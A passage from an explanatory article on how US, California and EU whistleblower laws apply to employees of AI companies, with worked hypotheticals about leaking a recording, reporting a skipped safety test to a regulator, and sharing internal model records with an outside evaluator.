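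SB 53 protects only employees responsible for the relevant risks. It clearly covers someone who tests models for biological risks, but probably not an engineer who maintains the chips and overhears that a test failed. That engineer would have to rely on the general whistleblower law, which requires a suspected breach of some law and not just a danger. Neither law protects people who go straight to a newspaper.

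The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers more people than SB 53 and doesn't require a breach to pose a catastrophic risk. Workers can report inside the company or directly to the authorities, including the European Commission's AI Office, which runs an anonymous reporting tool. Workers can go public if the authorities fail to act within the deadline, usually three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. An employer that punishes someone who has reported a breach must prove that it had another reason.

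The national laws that implement the directive differ. An OpenAI employee in Dublin should be able to use Ireland's law, but it is much less certain that someone in San Francisco could use any of these laws to challenge a dismissal by an American employer, even if their report was about a model sold in Europe.

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. Meta's staff were probably doing this when they signed the petition against the tracking software. The act gives less protection to employees who raise concerns about the public. In 2004 the labour board ruled against nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because their concern was for the residents and not their own conditions. A tester who complains that a model is dangerous could lose for the same reason,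 but would have a better case when complaining with colleagues about 80-hour weeks before a launch.

US securities rules forbid anyone to impede a person from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's agreements in July 2024 relied on this rule. It also applies to private companies, but the report has to concern securities law, for example that a company misled investors about its safety testing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud to their own managers. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would generally gain that protection once the companies' shares trade publicly.

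The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025 with supporters from both parties, would fill several gaps. It would protect people across the country who report a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill, which will expire if it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

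### Leaking a recording about low morale

Suppose an engineer in California secretly records a team meeting where colleagues complain about forced transfers and exhaustion, then sends the recording to a reporter. Whistleblower laws almost certainly wouldn't protect the engineer, because low morale is neither illegal nor a catastrophic risk.

The National Labor Relations Act might protect an engineer who complains to the press about transfers and working hours, because these are working conditions and employees can discuss them with the press. The engineer would have a stronger case if colleagues had agreed to publicise their complaints than if the engineer had acted alone out of anger. The Act would not protect a manager with authority over other staff, however sincere the complaint.

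The recording itself is the bigger problem, since recording a confidential conversation in California without everyone's consent can be a crime. It is uncertain whether a 30-person video call counts as confidential. If the company had made the recording, the engineer would avoid this problem but might still have broken a rule by copying the file. If executives also discussed an unreleased product in the meeting, the company would have a separate reason to dismiss the engineer. Describing the complaints to the reporter from memory would be much safer, but it would give readers weaker evidence.

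### Telling a regulator that a safety test was skipped

A tester at a large AI company in California discovers that managers released a model without the biological weapons test that the company's published framework requires. The tester writes to the state attorney general.

This is the best-protected of the three disclosures. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so skipping a promised test is probably a breach of the act, and the tester doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Federal law also gives immunity to people who pass trade secrets in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected breach of the law, but that immunity wouldn't justify copying thousands of unrelated files.

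The answer is less certain if the framework promised only "appropriate" testing. The company could argue that its experts had judged the test unnecessary, and the tester would then have to show the danger itself, which is harder. Companies therefore have an incentive to write vague frameworks, since breaking a specific promise gives employees something to report.

A tester in the EU could report the same facts to the AI Office, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for serious risks. A tester in Texas, for example, would be in a weaker position than one in California or the EU, because SB 53's employment protections may not cover workers outside California. They could still go to the Securities and Exchange Commission if the company had told investors that it had completed the test.

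### Sending internal data to an outside evaluator

In the last case, a safety researcher sends an outside evaluator internal records of a model's behaviour because the official summary leaves out something worrying. This is ordinary work if the company has authorised the researcher to share those records. Otherwise, the researcher probably has no legal protection in the United States.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, wrote of the October dismissals that California protects disclosures to the government or within a company, but not to private third parties or the press. He said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one, though he reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. Nolan agreed that the three researchers would probably not qualify as whistleblowers, based on the facts known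 at the time.

They might have a different claim if any of them had warned managers about a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, and that warning contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for their contacts with outsiders. They wrote in their letter that they could raise safety concerns openly at OpenAI, but they didn't identify a warning that led to their dismissal, so there is no public basis for judging such a claim.

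Many disputes over evaluators are likely to be about whether an employee had permission to share information with them. A contract might allow METR to see "relevant" records without defining the word. A manager might also encourage staff to be helpful, while a general policy forbids sharing anything about infrastructure. A researcher could follow two of these and break the third. At-will employment favors the company in these disputes, since it can dismiss someone over an honest misunderstanding.

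European law is also unclear here. A confidential email to a private evaluator seems to fall outside all three of the directive's routes, because the evaluator is neither the employer nor a public authority and the email doesn't put the information before the public. The UK's AI Security Institute is a public body that does this testing, but SB 53 mentions only California's attorney general and federal authorities, and whether a foreign agency counts under the state's general law appears to be untested. In each of these cases, the researcher would be safer getting written permission first or taking the records to a lawyer or regulator, even if the evaluator would understand them better.
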